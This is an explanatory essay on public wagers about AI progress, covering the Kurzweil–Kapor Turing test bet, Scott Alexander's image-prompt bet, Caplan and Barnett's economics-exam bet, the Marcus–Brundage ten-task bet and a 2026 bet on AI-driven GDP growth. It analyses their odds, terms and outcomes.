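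Forecasters disagree about who will win. In October 2025 the Metaculus question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor Longbet?* (Barnett, 2020) was at 85%, with 525 forecasters. A month later Manifold's main market on the bet, which Reeves created, was at 52%, according to the prices listed beside *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version of the Turing test?*. By June 2026 the main market had risen only to 54%, with 985 traders.

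Different wording doesn't seem to explain the gap. In November 2025, a Manifold market with the same title as the Metaculus question stood at 55%. Another Manifold market, *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, resolves "Yes" only if the Long Now Foundation announces that Kurzweil has won. That condition should be harder to meet than one about what AI can do, yet the market was at 60% in July 2025.

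Incentives probably explain part of the gap, since Manifold traders have to tie up play money and Metaculus forecasters don't. A Manifold trader who believed the 85% figure could have bought at 52% and expected to gain about 63% by the start of 2030, or roughly 13% a year. That is a modest return for a four-year wait when other markets pay out within weeks, so traders who agree with Metaculus may not bother to push the price up.

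The 85% may also be too high. In October 2025, the median forecast on a separate Metaculus question about a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test was May 2029 (Metaculus, 2022), which implies a chance only a little above 50% of a pass before 2030. That question has different criteria and fewer forecasters, but its test is close to the one in the bet. Some people answering the 85% question may be forecasting whether AI could pass and paying less attention to whether a test session will happen.

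These two probabilities can be far apart. Someone who is 90% sure that a computer could pass, but gives only a 60% chance that a committee would then test it properly and declare a pass, should put Kurzweil's chances at 54%. Traders have also considered a concession, which would settle the bet without a session because the foundation accepts the bettors' agreement. Kapor might concede if he became convinced that a computer could pass, and Kurzweil might if the best systems remained too honest, or too obviously capable, to be mistaken for people.

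## Bets on language and image models that were lost within months

Language and image models are easy to test, because anyone with access can type in a prompt or an exam question and look at the result. The Kapor–Kurzweil bet is much harder to test, and nobody has held an official session for it in more than twenty years. In 2022 and 2023, capability skeptics made three well-known bets on tests of language and image models, with deadlines three to eight years away. In two of them, a skeptic decided within a year that he had probably lost. The third, on images, took almost its full three years to settle, although the optimist claimed victory after three months.

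### Five pictures

DALL-E 2, which OpenAI released in 2022, drew attractive pictures but often mixed up the parts of a description. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, guessed that somewhat better models would fix the problem. A commenter named Vitor doubted it because he thought the mistakes showed that such programs had no internal model of the world. In June 2022 they bet $100 at even odds, with a deadline in June 2025.

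They agreed on five prompts, each combining several objects in a stated arrangement:

- a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder, and a key in the raven's mouth
- a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail through a desert
- an astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick
- a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

Each prompt also named a style, such as stained glass or pixel art. The model would draw ten pictures per prompt and pass if at least one was correct in every detail. Alexander would win if the model passed at least three of the five prompts. The essayist Gwern would settle any disagreement.

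A model could meet these terms without drawing the scenes reliably. Suppose each picture has a 10% chance of being right. The chance that at least one of ten pictures is right is then 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. With a 65% chance on each prompt, a model would pass three or more of the five 77% of the time, so it would probably have won the bet for Alexander.

DALL-E 2 scored 0 out of 5, and one of its attempts merged the fox with the astronaut. In September 2022 Alexander announced that he had won the bet because Google's Imagen got the cat, the llama and the basketball right. Robots had replaced the people in the prompts because some models of the time would not draw people. Vitor did not agree that he had lost. Gary Marcus objected that a few successes on five prompts could not show that a program understood how the parts of a sentence fit together.

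Edwin Chen, who runs the data-labeling company Surge, had his evaluators grade the pictures. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reports that they accepted only the cat, for a score of 1 out of 5. The llama had no clear bell on its tail, and the closest thing to one looked more like a globe. The robot with the basketball did not look much like a farmer, nor its surroundings much like a cathedral, and the ball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew his claim.

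Chen's team tried again in January 2024 with DALL-E 3 and Midjourney, to settle a forecasting question on whether any AI would have met the bet's terms by the end of 2023. Neither model met them. Alexander won the bet in 2025 with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Alexander was right about the direction of progress and badly wrong about where it stood in September 2022. Even when a picture must be "correct in every particular", someone who wants it to pass can easily see a bell in a globe. The independent graders helped because neither bettor could be trusted to grade the pictures alone. Marcus's point about the small number of prompts still applies to the final result, but Vitor had accepted those five prompts as a test of whether the mistakes would last.

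### An economist's midterm

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, had won all 24 of his settled bets by early 2023. Friends kept praising ChatGPT to him, and his colleague Alex Tabarrok assured him that it could already beat most of their economics students. Caplan expected it to earn a C−, the grade he gives students who repeat slogans without much understanding. His *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D* reports that ChatGPT scored 31 out of 100 on his 2022 labor economics exam.

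Matthew Barnett, a researcher who follows AI trends, was surprised that Caplan found this unimpressive, since ten years earlier no program could have given a coherent answer. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had compared the reaction to dismissing a chess-playing horse because it wins only three games in ten. Barnett offered a bet, and Caplan published the terms in *AI Bet!*.

By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses. The AI gets one attempt at each, and Caplan grades its answers as he would a student's. Barnett wins $500 if it earns at least an A− on five of the six. Otherwise, Caplan wins $500. Barnett can appeal to Tabarrok, who may throw out an unfair exam and substitute an earlier one. If Tabarrok throws out more than four, the bet is cancelled. Caplan's grading is not blind and he has money at stake, so it was generous of him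 to accept Tabarrok as judge, since Tabarrok had already taken the other side of the argument.

Barnett paid his $500 in January 2023. If he wins, he presumably gets it back plus Caplan's $500, since otherwise he would only recover his own money, but this isn't explicit in the terms. Caplan writes that the amounts allow for expected inflation, but Barnett also gave up six years of interest. At 5% a year, his $500 would have grown to about $670, so he needed roughly a 67% chance of winning to break even.

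OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, two months after the bet began. A reader, Collin Gray, gave it the same exam, and Caplan graded the answers. Barnett ran the exam separately and tried to imitate Caplan's strict marking. An A required 60 points.

| Question (maximum points) | ChatGPT, graded by Caplan | GPT-4, graded by Caplan | GPT-4, graded by Barnett |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackouts and the demand for labor (10) | 4 | 6 | 10 |
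| Krugman on job losses (10) | 2 | 10 | 7 |
| Licensing car mechanics (10) | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Landsburg on immigration (10) | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Credit markets and schooling (10) | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| IQ and the return to college (10) | 3 | 8 | 10 |
| Inflation and the minimum wage (20) | 6 | 17 | 8 |
| Immigration and productivity (20) | 7 | 15 | 9 |
| Total (100) | 31 | 73 | 66 |

The 73 that Caplan gave GPT-4 would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. The two GPT-4 columns show how much a grade can depend on the attempt and the grader. GPT-4 answered "false" to the credit-market question for Gray and "true" for Barnett. Its two answers on the minimum wage made much the same mistake about demand, but Caplan gave one 17 points and Barnett gave the other 8. Barnett wrote in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* that he was not yet sure the model could win the bet.

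Caplan first suspected that GPT-4's training data included the answers, since he had published them in January. Friends who knew the field assured him that it had no new training data. He then ruled out that explanation by giving GPT-4 an exam from a course he had never taught before (Caplan, 2023, *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*). GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class. Some readers thought the grading was arbitrary, and one complained that Caplan took off points for failing to call a universal basic income obviously misguided. If that complaint is fair, the grading was too harsh, which makes the result more impressive for the bet.

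In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan admitted that he had been wrong about the technology but did not concede the bet. He gave himself a 10–15% chance of winning through luck and noted that inflation was reducing the value of what he would have to repay. The bet was still unsettled in March 2024, when Metaculus' *The Bryan Caplan Collection* (2024) described him as not yet having lost a public bet. A Manifold market put his chances at 7% in February 2025.

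Caplan's original forecast makes clear why the bet had looked attractive to him. He wrote that he would not have been surprised by a C in 2023, a B three years later, and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. If each of the six exams were an independent coin toss between an A and a B, the chance of at least five As would be

(6 + 1) / 2⁶ = 7/64 ≈ 11%

so he could expect to win almost nine times out of ten. But the same formula turns quickly against him as the model improves. An AI that earns an A on 90% of exams gets at least five out of six 89% of the time, which is about the chance Caplan gave Barnett after seeing GPT-4.

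### Seven conditions and two takers

Barnett had been on the skeptical side of an earlier bet. In April 2022 a post on the forum LessWrong gave a better than 30% chance that AI would reach extremely dangerous capabilities within three to seven years. It urged the leaders of effective altruism, a movement that funds much of the work on AI risk, to sound the alarm. Barnett and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu replied with *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do whatever people can do intellectually.)

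They listed seven events and offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one would happen. They offered even odds for a deadline of 1 January 2026 and 3 to 1 odds for 1 January 2030, with the other side risking three times as much as they did. The table lists the events and Barnett's view of each when he reconsidered the bet in late 2022.

| Event | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects | Guessing gives 25%, and the trend pointed above 90% within a few years |
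| A training run using over 10³⁰ operations, or hardware worth $1 billion at cloud prices | The computing used was doubling every six months, so this would happen if the trend continued |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems need only routine steps |
| Over 80% on the competition-level coding problems in APPS, with one answer each | Incorrect programs could pass the tests |
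| A gold medal at the IMO | Christiano may have exaggerated how hard this is |
| A robot that reliably handles a dishwasher and puts the dishes away at nearly human speed | He still expected to be right |
| Under one major mistake per 100,000 miles by Tesla's self-driving system | Most people drive much further than that in a lifetime |

Tomás B. accepted the bet on the 2026 deadline, staking $500 against Barnett's $500, and Nathan Helm-Burger accepted the one on the 2030 deadline, staking $1,500 against Barnett's $500. Barnett said at the time that he would probably lose the 2030 bet, but he took it because he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even.

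Some readers complained that the offer did not contradict the post it answered. Someone who gives dangerous AI a 30% chance has no reason to accept a bet that requires 75% confidence in something else. Barnett answered that his seven events fell far short of AGI, so anyone worried about AGI should think them much more likely than 30%. His argument holds for the mathematics and coding conditions, but several readers thought an AI could become dangerous without being able to load a dishwasher. Another reader objected that Helm-Burger's side could earn only 33% over almost eight years, less than the expected return on an index fund.

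In fact the even-odds offer was poor for Barnett and Besiroglu, and the arithmetic of the list is part of the reason. They lost if any two of the seven events happened. If each had an independent chance *r* of happening, their chance of losing was

1 − (1 − *r*)⁷ − 7*r*(1 − *r*)⁶

If *r* is 30%, the skeptics' chance of losing is 67%. The bet was worth offering only if *r* was below about 23%, so they could have thought each event unlikely and still been wrong to offer it. The events were correlated, since general progress in AI would make several of them more likely together, and this lowers the skeptics' chance of losing. With *r* still at 30%, that chance would be only 30% if all seven happened or failed together, so the true figure was somewhere between 30% and 67%.

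### Conceding before the conditions fell

The first large gain came on MATH, where the best published score was 6.9% when Barnett and Besiroglu made their offer. Google's Minerva model passed 50% less than three months later. Barnett then put his chance of winning at 50% for the 2026 deadline and 25% for 2030. These were exactly the break-even probabilities, so by his own estimate he no longer expected to profit on average from either bet. In November 2022 he announced that he would probably lose.

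Barnett conceded both bets on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, because he expected to lose and did not want to win on a technicality. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but the condition required more than 80% on each of the 57 subjects, and he doubted that GPT-4 had met it. Besiroglu conceded on 23 December 2023. Both men paid, and one of the winners accepted the money on the understanding that he might return it if the world turned out better than expected.

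Like Hawking in 2004, Barnett was persuaded by an argument to concede before the outcome was known. He had a better basis than Hawking, because the trends he cited were public and it would soon be clear, by the deadline, whether he was right. In February 2025, after both Barnett and Tamay had paid, Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* still put their chance at 8%, because that market resolves on the events they bet on.

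The IMO condition used Christiano's criteria, so the gold medals of July 2025 satisfied it. By then the other mathematics and benchmark conditions appear to have been met too, which is more than enough for the optimists to win. Neither the robot condition nor the Tesla condition seems to have been met by the 2026 deadline. Barnett was right to trust his judgment on the robot, but he gave up too quickly on the Tesla condition, which in 2022 he could hardly believe he had chosen. That condition also depended on Tesla publishing its error rate, including the errors that human drivers had prevented, so the skeptics would win it if the company didn't publish the rate.

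The computing condition could have caused a dispute if the bet had depended on it. One reader thought it required a company to own $1 billion of hardware and use it to train a model. Barnett said that the $1 billion had to be spent on a single model, so a $2 billion supercomputer that trained ten models would not necessarily count. The condition could be met years earlier under one reading than under the other.

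### Why present mistakes were a poor guide

Caplan wrote in January 2023 that at least 95% of new technologies "grossly" overpromise and underdeliver. A reader pointed out that someone who relies on that figure will be right 95% of the time but will miss every technology that matters until it is too obvious to ignore. The figure also had little bearing on the bet, which was about whether the best AI of the next six years would get better at economics exams, not whether ChatGPT would live up to the hype. The recent history of language models was more relevant to the bet than the history of technology in general. After GPT-4's result, Caplan wrote that base rates had clearly failed him.

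Barnett made a different mistake. He looked at the numbers but not at the test itself, relying on people who described MATH as very difficult, including its creators, and on examples bloggers had picked. When he downloaded the problems after Minerva's result, he found many that an ordinary calculation program could solve. He also found that the 6.9% record came from a version of GPT-2, a small model that was already old by 2022. Larger models could probably have scored much higher, but their developers had not published an attempt. The gap between 6.9% and 90% therefore looked far wider than it was.

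A fixed test also gives developers a definite target. Barnett and Besiroglu excluded any model that had trained on the test questions, which addresses outright copying, but a company can still focus on the kind of problem found in a well-known test. This matters less for Caplan's exams, because few companies would target one economist's exams, and GPT-4 did just as well on a new one.

### Whether the tests measured the right thing

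Barnett maintained that he had been wrong about benchmarks but much less wrong about AI. He thought there was "a huge gap" between AI doing well on benchmarks and AI reshaping the economy. After conceding, he wrote that his median date for an AI that scores very highly on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025 over two years. His median date for a radical transformation of human life had moved from around 2070 to 2047. He expected regulation, war or other setbacks to cause long delays even if the software was very capable.

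A reader objected that this was too small a change, because if slow progress on the seven conditions would have counted against short timelines, fast progress should count in their favor, and the original post had suggested 2025 to 2029. Barnett's position is more consistent than it looks, because he had already made the point about benchmarks when he took the bets in April 2022. But that point also means the bets were a weak test of what he cared about most. He had chosen benchmarks because people who expected sudden progress and people who expected gradual progress could both accept them.

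Readers of Caplan's blog raised the same doubt about exams. One joked that studies show very little overlap between what AIs do in school and the skills they need on the job, which is close to what Caplan argues about students. Another expected AI to become extremely useful but would not have taken Barnett's side, arguing that companies had little reason to build an AI that passes exams. That reader would have preferred a bet on work with clear economic value, such as marketing copy or television scripts.

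Robin Hanson, whose 1990 paper proposed betting as a way to reform science, bet that OpenAI's GPT line of language models would bring in less than $1 billion from customers before 2025. The Metaculus question *Will Robin Hanson win a bet* (2020) opened in August of that year, soon after the release of GPT-3, and resolved "No", so Hanson lost.

Revenue avoids some of the problems with benchmarks. A developer can't earn $1 billion by training on last year's questions, and customers have to find the product worth paying for. Hanson's loss is therefore better evidence than any exam grade against the claim that language models were impressive but useless. It isn't evidence against Barnett's view of the economy, though, because $1 billion is less than one hundred-thousandth of annual world output, and many ordinary software products earn more.

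## The Marcus–Brundage bet and its ten tasks

Bettors who think any single benchmark is too narrow can combine several tasks in one bet. On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October after six years, agreed on ten tasks, ranging from following the plot of a film to making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they write that success on eight would be strong evidence that AI had become general, the G in AGI.

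Brundage wins if AI systems can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, and Marcus donates $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage donates $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Marcus (2022) had already drafted a $100,000 bet against Elon Musk. The ten tasks come from lists Marcus published in 2023 and 2024. He and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen, because these depend on hardware and Brundage had followed robotics less closely.

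### What the odds express

Brundage's break-even probability is

20,000 / (20,000 + 2,000) ≈ 91%

and Marcus's is only 9%. Marcus could have thought Brundage 90% likely to be right and still expected to come out slightly ahead. The two men later added a note saying that the odds reflect Brundage's strong confidence and advising readers "not to infer Gary's beliefs from the odds".

The 91% may be too high, because both men pledged to donate their full amounts whoever wins and, as on Long Bets, the result decides only which charities benefit. If Brundage was going to give away $20,000 anyway and values a dollar to Marcus's charity at half a dollar to his own, he breaks even (in thousands of dollars, and ignoring what Marcus would otherwise have done with his $2,000) when

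22*p* + 11(1 − *p*) = 20

which gives *p* = 9/11, or about 82%. That is still a very confident forecast, and it matches what he said elsewhere. Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, records him predicting, "very roughly", something "pretty clearly superhuman in most respects" by the end of 2027.

### The tasks and the panel

A panel of judges, whom both men must approve, will decide the result. The judges have broad discretion, may consult anyone, and can take months. They must assess whether a task is technically feasible with modest resources, for example $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. A task can count even if nobody has built a system for it, perhaps because it would be unprofitable. Developers may adapt a system to a task to some degree, but ten completely separate systems would not satisfy the terms.

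The feasibility rule is fair to Brundage but awkward for the panel. At the suggested limit, testing all ten tasks could require $10 million of computing to settle a $22,000 bet, and the terms do not specify who would pay. The judges will probably rely on systems that companies have already built.

The terms also leave most of the testing methods open. The table lists each task, what the judges would need to see, and people who could assess it.

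| Task | Evidence that would count | Who could judge it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new mainstream film | Knows when to laugh, explains characters and plot twists, and summarizes without spoilers or inventions | People who have just seen the film |
| 2. Follow a new mainstream novel | Reliable answers about plot and motives that go beyond the literal text | People who have just read the novel |
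| 3. Write brief biographies and obituaries | *New York Times* length and quality, with no obvious inventions | An obituary editor and a fact-checker |
| 4. Learn almost any new video game | Masters the basics within minutes or hours and solves original puzzles in the game's world | Experienced players and the game's designers |
| 5. Write legal briefs | Cogent, persuasive argument and no invented cases | Trial lawyers, with a clerk to look up the cases |
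| 6. Write programs of over 10,000 lines | Reliably bug-free code from a plain-language description, not existing libraries glued together | Software testers and the person who asked for the program |
| 7. Write Pulitzer-caliber books | Both fiction and nonfiction, with little or no human involvement | Critics or former prize jurors who don't know the author |
| 8. Write Oscar-caliber screenplays | Scripts comparable to prizewinners, with little or no human involvement | Screenwriters and producers who don't know the author |
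| 9. Make Nobel-caliber discoveries | A confirmed, paradigm-shifting result, with little or no human involvement | Scientists in the field |
| 10. Translate published proofs into a form that a computer can check | Success on 20 papers out of 20, from different areas of mathematics | A proof-checking program and mathematicians |

### Proofs, programs and citations

The task of translating written proofs into formal ones is the easiest to judge. A program can check each finished proof, but mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the one in the paper. The task originally covered "arbitrary" proofs from the literature. Marcus and Brundage narrowed it after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns and discussed them with Ernest Davis, who had framed the task. The papers should now use only theorems and definitions that existing libraries of formal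 mathematics contain, or that the system can connect to those libraries with limited extra reading.

The system has to succeed on all 20 papers. If the outcome for each paper is independent, a system with a 95% chance of formalizing each one has only a 36% chance of passing. It needs about a 97% chance per paper to have even odds.

AI systems seem close to completing the formalization task in late 2026. In October, OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of mathematical problems, as Zvi mentions in *AI #190*. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), many came with proofs written in Lean, a language that lets computers check them. Translating any paper a judge picks differs from writing and formalizing one's own proof, but the skills overlap heavily. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* already gave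 the task a 90% chance of success before 2030.

It is hard to check whether a long program is "bug-free", because testing can find bugs but can't prove that none remain. Experienced human programmers would probably fail this requirement if it were read literally. A reader of Marcus and Brundage also pointed out that 10,000 lines could be an operating-system kernel or a copy of a blogging site, and that some programming languages fit far more logic into a line than others.

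AI companies now write very large amounts of code with their own models. Zvi reports that a small team at Anthropic took five months to build Scion, an internal replacement for the code-hosting service GitHub. That is good evidence about speed, but the team were presumably experts, and the bet is about whether someone who isn't a programmer can reliably get a working program. The panel could reasonably count the task as passed by 2027 if it accepts the standard of a good commercial program.

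The cases cited in a legal brief can be looked up to confirm that they exist, but lawyers must judge whether the brief is persuasive. One reader suggested adding a program that catches a model's false statements before anyone sees them. The bet's terms seem to allow this, since they permit some tailoring, and it would make invented cases fairly easy to deal with. How many briefs the judges will ask for is a harder question. A system that invents a case in 1% of its briefs has a 99% chance of producing one brief without invented cases, but only a 37% chance of producing 100 in a row.

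The formalization task is the only one of the ten with a stated number of trials. Another reader raised the lack of such limits as a general objection, because a single lucky success could be mistaken for ability. Marcus and Brundage could set a number of trials for the other nine tasks before the panel begins.

### Films, novels, obituaries and games

Reading and understanding a novel was probably the first of the ten tasks that AI could do. Taylor thought systems could "perhaps" pass it by the end of 2025, and the Metaculus forecasters had given it a 99% chance before 2030. Understanding a film is harder because a system has to follow pictures, voices and comic timing for two hours, but one that reads novels well already has much of the necessary understanding of motives and plot.

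The answers may be harder for the panel to judge than for the systems to produce. Readers of the bet argued about whether the killer in *No Country for Old Men* murders the hero's wife. One was sure he does, because the killer checks the soles of his shoes as he leaves the house, and thought any AI that missed this could not be AGI. Marcus said he won't be a judge, but would accept an answer that gives considerations on each side when a film is ambiguous.

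Obituaries require accurate facts as well as good prose. The terms forbid only "obvious" hallucinations, so a wrong middle name might not matter, whereas a single invented case would make a legal brief fail. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test of related skills, in which AI models did real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, including drafting short articles, and were held to the standards the group expects of its staff. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. The test was not about obituaries, and an average over varied tasks is weak evidence about any one of them, but the result suggests that models still make errors an editor would have to fix.

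The 2026 evidence on video games is mixed. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat Slay the Spire, a difficult strategy game, to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty. But the bet is about learning new games quickly, and models could have read a great deal about Slay the Spire in training. A benchmark built around a complex board game is a closer test of that ability, and in July Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) said the benchmark suggests AI "struggles to learn from experience". The test predates Fable 5.1 and Astra, so its result may already be out of date, and a year of similar progress could be enough for AI to complete the bet's video game task.

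### Books, screenplays and discoveries

No program can check whether a novel deserves a Pulitzer Prize. The judges also can't wait for real prizes, which might exclude AI authors and in science often come years after the work, so they will have to decide what "caliber" means.

One reader suggested a blind test for the books and screenplays. Judges would read unfamiliar works, some by AI and some by prizewinning writers, and AI would pass if the judges placed at least one of its texts among the prizewinners. This is a sensible start, but a system could pass by luck if it submitted enough texts. A person who generated 1,000 novels and picked the best would also be doing much of an editor's job, which the limit on human involvement should rule out. Nonfiction is a further difficulty because prizewinning books often depend on years of interviews and archive visits.

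Neither writing task looks close to being achieved. A heading in Zvi's October 2026 roundup reads "Writing still needs work." The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, found that broad audience acclaim for AI-made film "remained unestablished" in 2026. This is only indirect evidence about screenplays, because a film can fail for reasons unrelated to its script. Critics might be slow to praise a book they knew a machine had written, which is a good reason to hide the author's identity from them.

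Scientific discovery has moved faster. Nature describes a second round of First Proof, a contest in which AI systems attempt research-level mathematics problems. None of the four competing systems solved three of the problems. Johannes Schmitt, a mathematician on the team from ETH Zurich, said that in some cases the systems lacked "one more critical and unexpected idea" that the human solution used. OpenAI then released hundreds of its own solutions in October.

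Those solutions may still not meet the terms. The task requires a paradigm shift, and answering questions people have already posed does not necessarily change how they think about a subject. There is also no Nobel Prize in mathematics, so the panel would have to decide whether a great theorem counts as a scientific discovery. One reader mentioned AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, whose developers shared a Nobel Prize in 2024. It would probably fail the condition on human involvement, because it was a specialized program and people chose the problem and designed the method. Even so, AI now looks more likely to pass the discovery task than either of the other two prize-level tasks.

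### Why three failures are enough

Marcus wins if AI fails at three or more of the ten tasks, and the obvious candidates are the books, the screenplays and the discoveries. If AI fails at all three, Brundage loses even if AI does the other seven. If it manages only one of them, it has to do all seven of the others for Brundage to win.

If all ten tasks were equally likely and independent, each would need about an 89% chance of success for Brundage to reach his break-even probability of 91%, but they are neither equally likely nor independent. If the three prize-level tasks each have a 30% chance and the other seven each have a 95% chance, Brundage wins 52% of the time when all the results are independent, mainly because he needs only one of the three prize-level tasks if the other seven succeed. If the three prize-level tasks always pass or fail together, he wins only 30% of the time.

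The real chances lie between these cases. A strict panel could reject both the books and the screenplays for the same reasons, and a model that invents facts would have trouble with obituaries, briefs and film summaries. A general advance in AI would help with all ten tasks. Correlation can also favor Brundage. If every task had an 80% chance, he would win 68% of the time if the results were independent and 80% if all ten passed or failed together.

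Several readers complained that the prize-level tasks go beyond AGI, since hardly any human could do them, and one told Marcus he had probably got a good deal. They have a point. If AI could reliably do the other seven tasks by 2027 but none of these three, Marcus would technically win, even though AI could do nearly everything on the list that an ordinary adult or a working professional can. Stopping at seven would therefore be only weak evidence against AGI, although eight successes would be strong evidence for it. Another reader offered to join Marcus's side with a threshold of seven or even six, and a win for the skeptics on those terms would be more informative.

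### Forecasts and updates

Immediately after the bet, in *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus predicted with high confidence that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. He added that he would not be shocked if none were reliably solved. In September 2025, a Manifold market listed beside *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* still gave a 28% chance that an AI would solve more than four that year.

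Marcus later judged his own prediction correct and said that "maybe" no system had solved any of the tasks. Taylor also marked it correct. The prediction was fairly safe, however, because it covered only the first of the bet's three years and required one system to do all the tasks, while the bet allows several systems.

Metaculus forecasters have favored Marcus from the start. In January 2025 the 54 people who had made a prediction gave him 83% and Brundage 17%. At those odds, the bet has an expected loss for Brundage of

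0.83 × $20,000 − 0.17 × $2,000 = $16,260

measured in donations that go to Marcus's choice of charity instead of his own. By November 2025 Metaculus' *Gary Marcus's AI Forecasts* had Marcus at 85.5%. That figure predates the 2026 results in games and mathematics, which make several of the tasks more likely to pass. They do less for Brundage's overall chances, because he still needs at least one prize-level success and almost everything else.

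Neither man appears to have conceded or disputed the terms since the early clarifications. In his predictions for 2026, Marcus wrote that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027 and doubted that many people would still publicly disagree. Some people still did. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying he was "basically 70 to 80% there" and expected AGI within a couple of years. Even if Brockman is right about the timing, Brundage could lose, because the AGI Brockman described would handle almost any intellectual task on a computer but would remain "jagged", or uneven, and Brundage loses if AI fails more than two of the ten tasks.

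## Bets settled by economic statistics

After losing his 2022 bets, Matthew Barnett still thought a model could do very well on benchmarks long before it changed the economy. Some bettors have therefore bet on the economy itself, as the essayist Freddie deBoer did in an offer to Scott Alexander. Figures that governments or companies already publish can settle such a bet without a panel to judge novels or proofs. Econlib (2016) describes a similar bet outside AI, in which the economist Tyler Cowen bet Caplan, $10 against $1, that US unemployment would not fall below 5% before September 2033. The official rate fell from 5.0% to 4.9% in January 2016, so Caplan won almost 18 years before the deadline.

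However, these figures measure what the bettors disagree about less directly. Recessions and government policy also affect output and unemployment, and AI could become extremely capable without affecting either much before the deadline.

### The growth bet of August 2026

On 14 August 2026, the macroeconomist Benjamin Moll used the social network X to propose a bet on AI-driven growth, and the parties agreed on terms within two days. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the fast-growth side wins if, by the end of 2033, US real GDP per head rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year. Real GDP is the value of everything a country produces, adjusted for inflation. The stakes total $60,000 against $240,000 across three separate bets.

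| Fast-growth side | Stake | Opponent | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill, a philosopher | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie, an AI researcher | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |

At odds of 4 to 1, the fast-growth side needs at least a 20% chance of winning to break even, and Moll and Ho need at least 80%. The terms call 20% the "implied probability" of fast growth, but no one betting has to believe the probability is 20%. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sides with Moll but describes the disagreement as sincere on both sides.

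The result depends on a quarterly series from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the US agency that calculates GDP. For each quarter, the bettors compare real GDP per head with the highest value recorded in any quarter up to a year earlier. Moll's side added this rule to exclude rebounds from recessions.

Suppose GDP per head stands at a record 100 in the second quarter of 2030 and reaches 116 in the second quarter of 2031. That is 16% above the old peak, so the fast-growth side wins as soon as the BEA publishes the figure.

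Suppose a deep recession cuts GDP per head from 100 in early 2030 to 85 in early 2031, and it recovers to 102 a year later. That is growth of 20% in a year, but GDP per head is only 2% above its earlier peak, so the quarter doesn't count. To count, it would have had to reach 115, or 35% above the low point.

Under this rule, the fast-growth side would also lose if US GDP per head grew by a steady 14% a year from the end of 2026 to the end of 2033, even though output per head would then be 2.5 times as high.

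Another clause, based on a point MacAskill raised, counts only human beings in the population. If official statistics ever counted AI systems as people, GDP per head could fall sharply while the economy boomed. The clause doesn't change how output is measured, so the fast-growth side would get no credit for things AI systems produced that the BEA didn't count as output.

The BEA revises its figures, so if a release shows a close result, with growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors wait for the agency's third estimate for that quarter. Revisions after the bet has settled do not reopen it. If the BEA drops the series or the result is unclear, a neutral arbiter will decide. The bettors have not named one, and agreeing on one would be harder during a dispute over $300,000 than in 2026.

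The amounts are in August 2026 dollars and rise with consumer prices. At 3% annual inflation, MacAskill's $10,000 would become about $12,500 by early 2034. There is no escrow, so everyone can keep his money invested until then, whereas Barnett paid Caplan in advance on their exam bet. But the winners have only the losers' reputations to rely on, and Ho would owe $200,000 plus inflation if he lost. Each man owes money only to his own opponents, so Moll would not have to cover Ho's debt. If MacAskill wins, Moll will send the $40,000 to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks. The others take cash, which may be worth less to them in a much richer world.

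### Why Moll expects slower growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) write that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening and will continue. But they think GDP growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and call 4–5% a more reasonable baseline, compared with about 2% now.

They first suggest estimating how much richer people will be in 15 years and working out the growth rate from the answer. Becoming twice as rich would take growth of only 4.7% a year. Growth of 16.6% a year would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30.

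This is a useful check on forecasts of sustained growth, such as the 30% a year "and beyond" that they quote from the AI writer Leopold Aschenbrenner. It counts less against the bet, which requires only one exceptional year. Fourteen years of 2% growth and one of 15% would leave people about 52% richer, an average gain of 2.8% a year.

Moll and Imas accept that a standard textbook model can produce explosive growth. Normally, adding machines to a fixed number of workers brings smaller and smaller gains. If machines can replace the workers too, labor no longer holds back output. But they argue that double-digit growth in practice requires five things to be true together:

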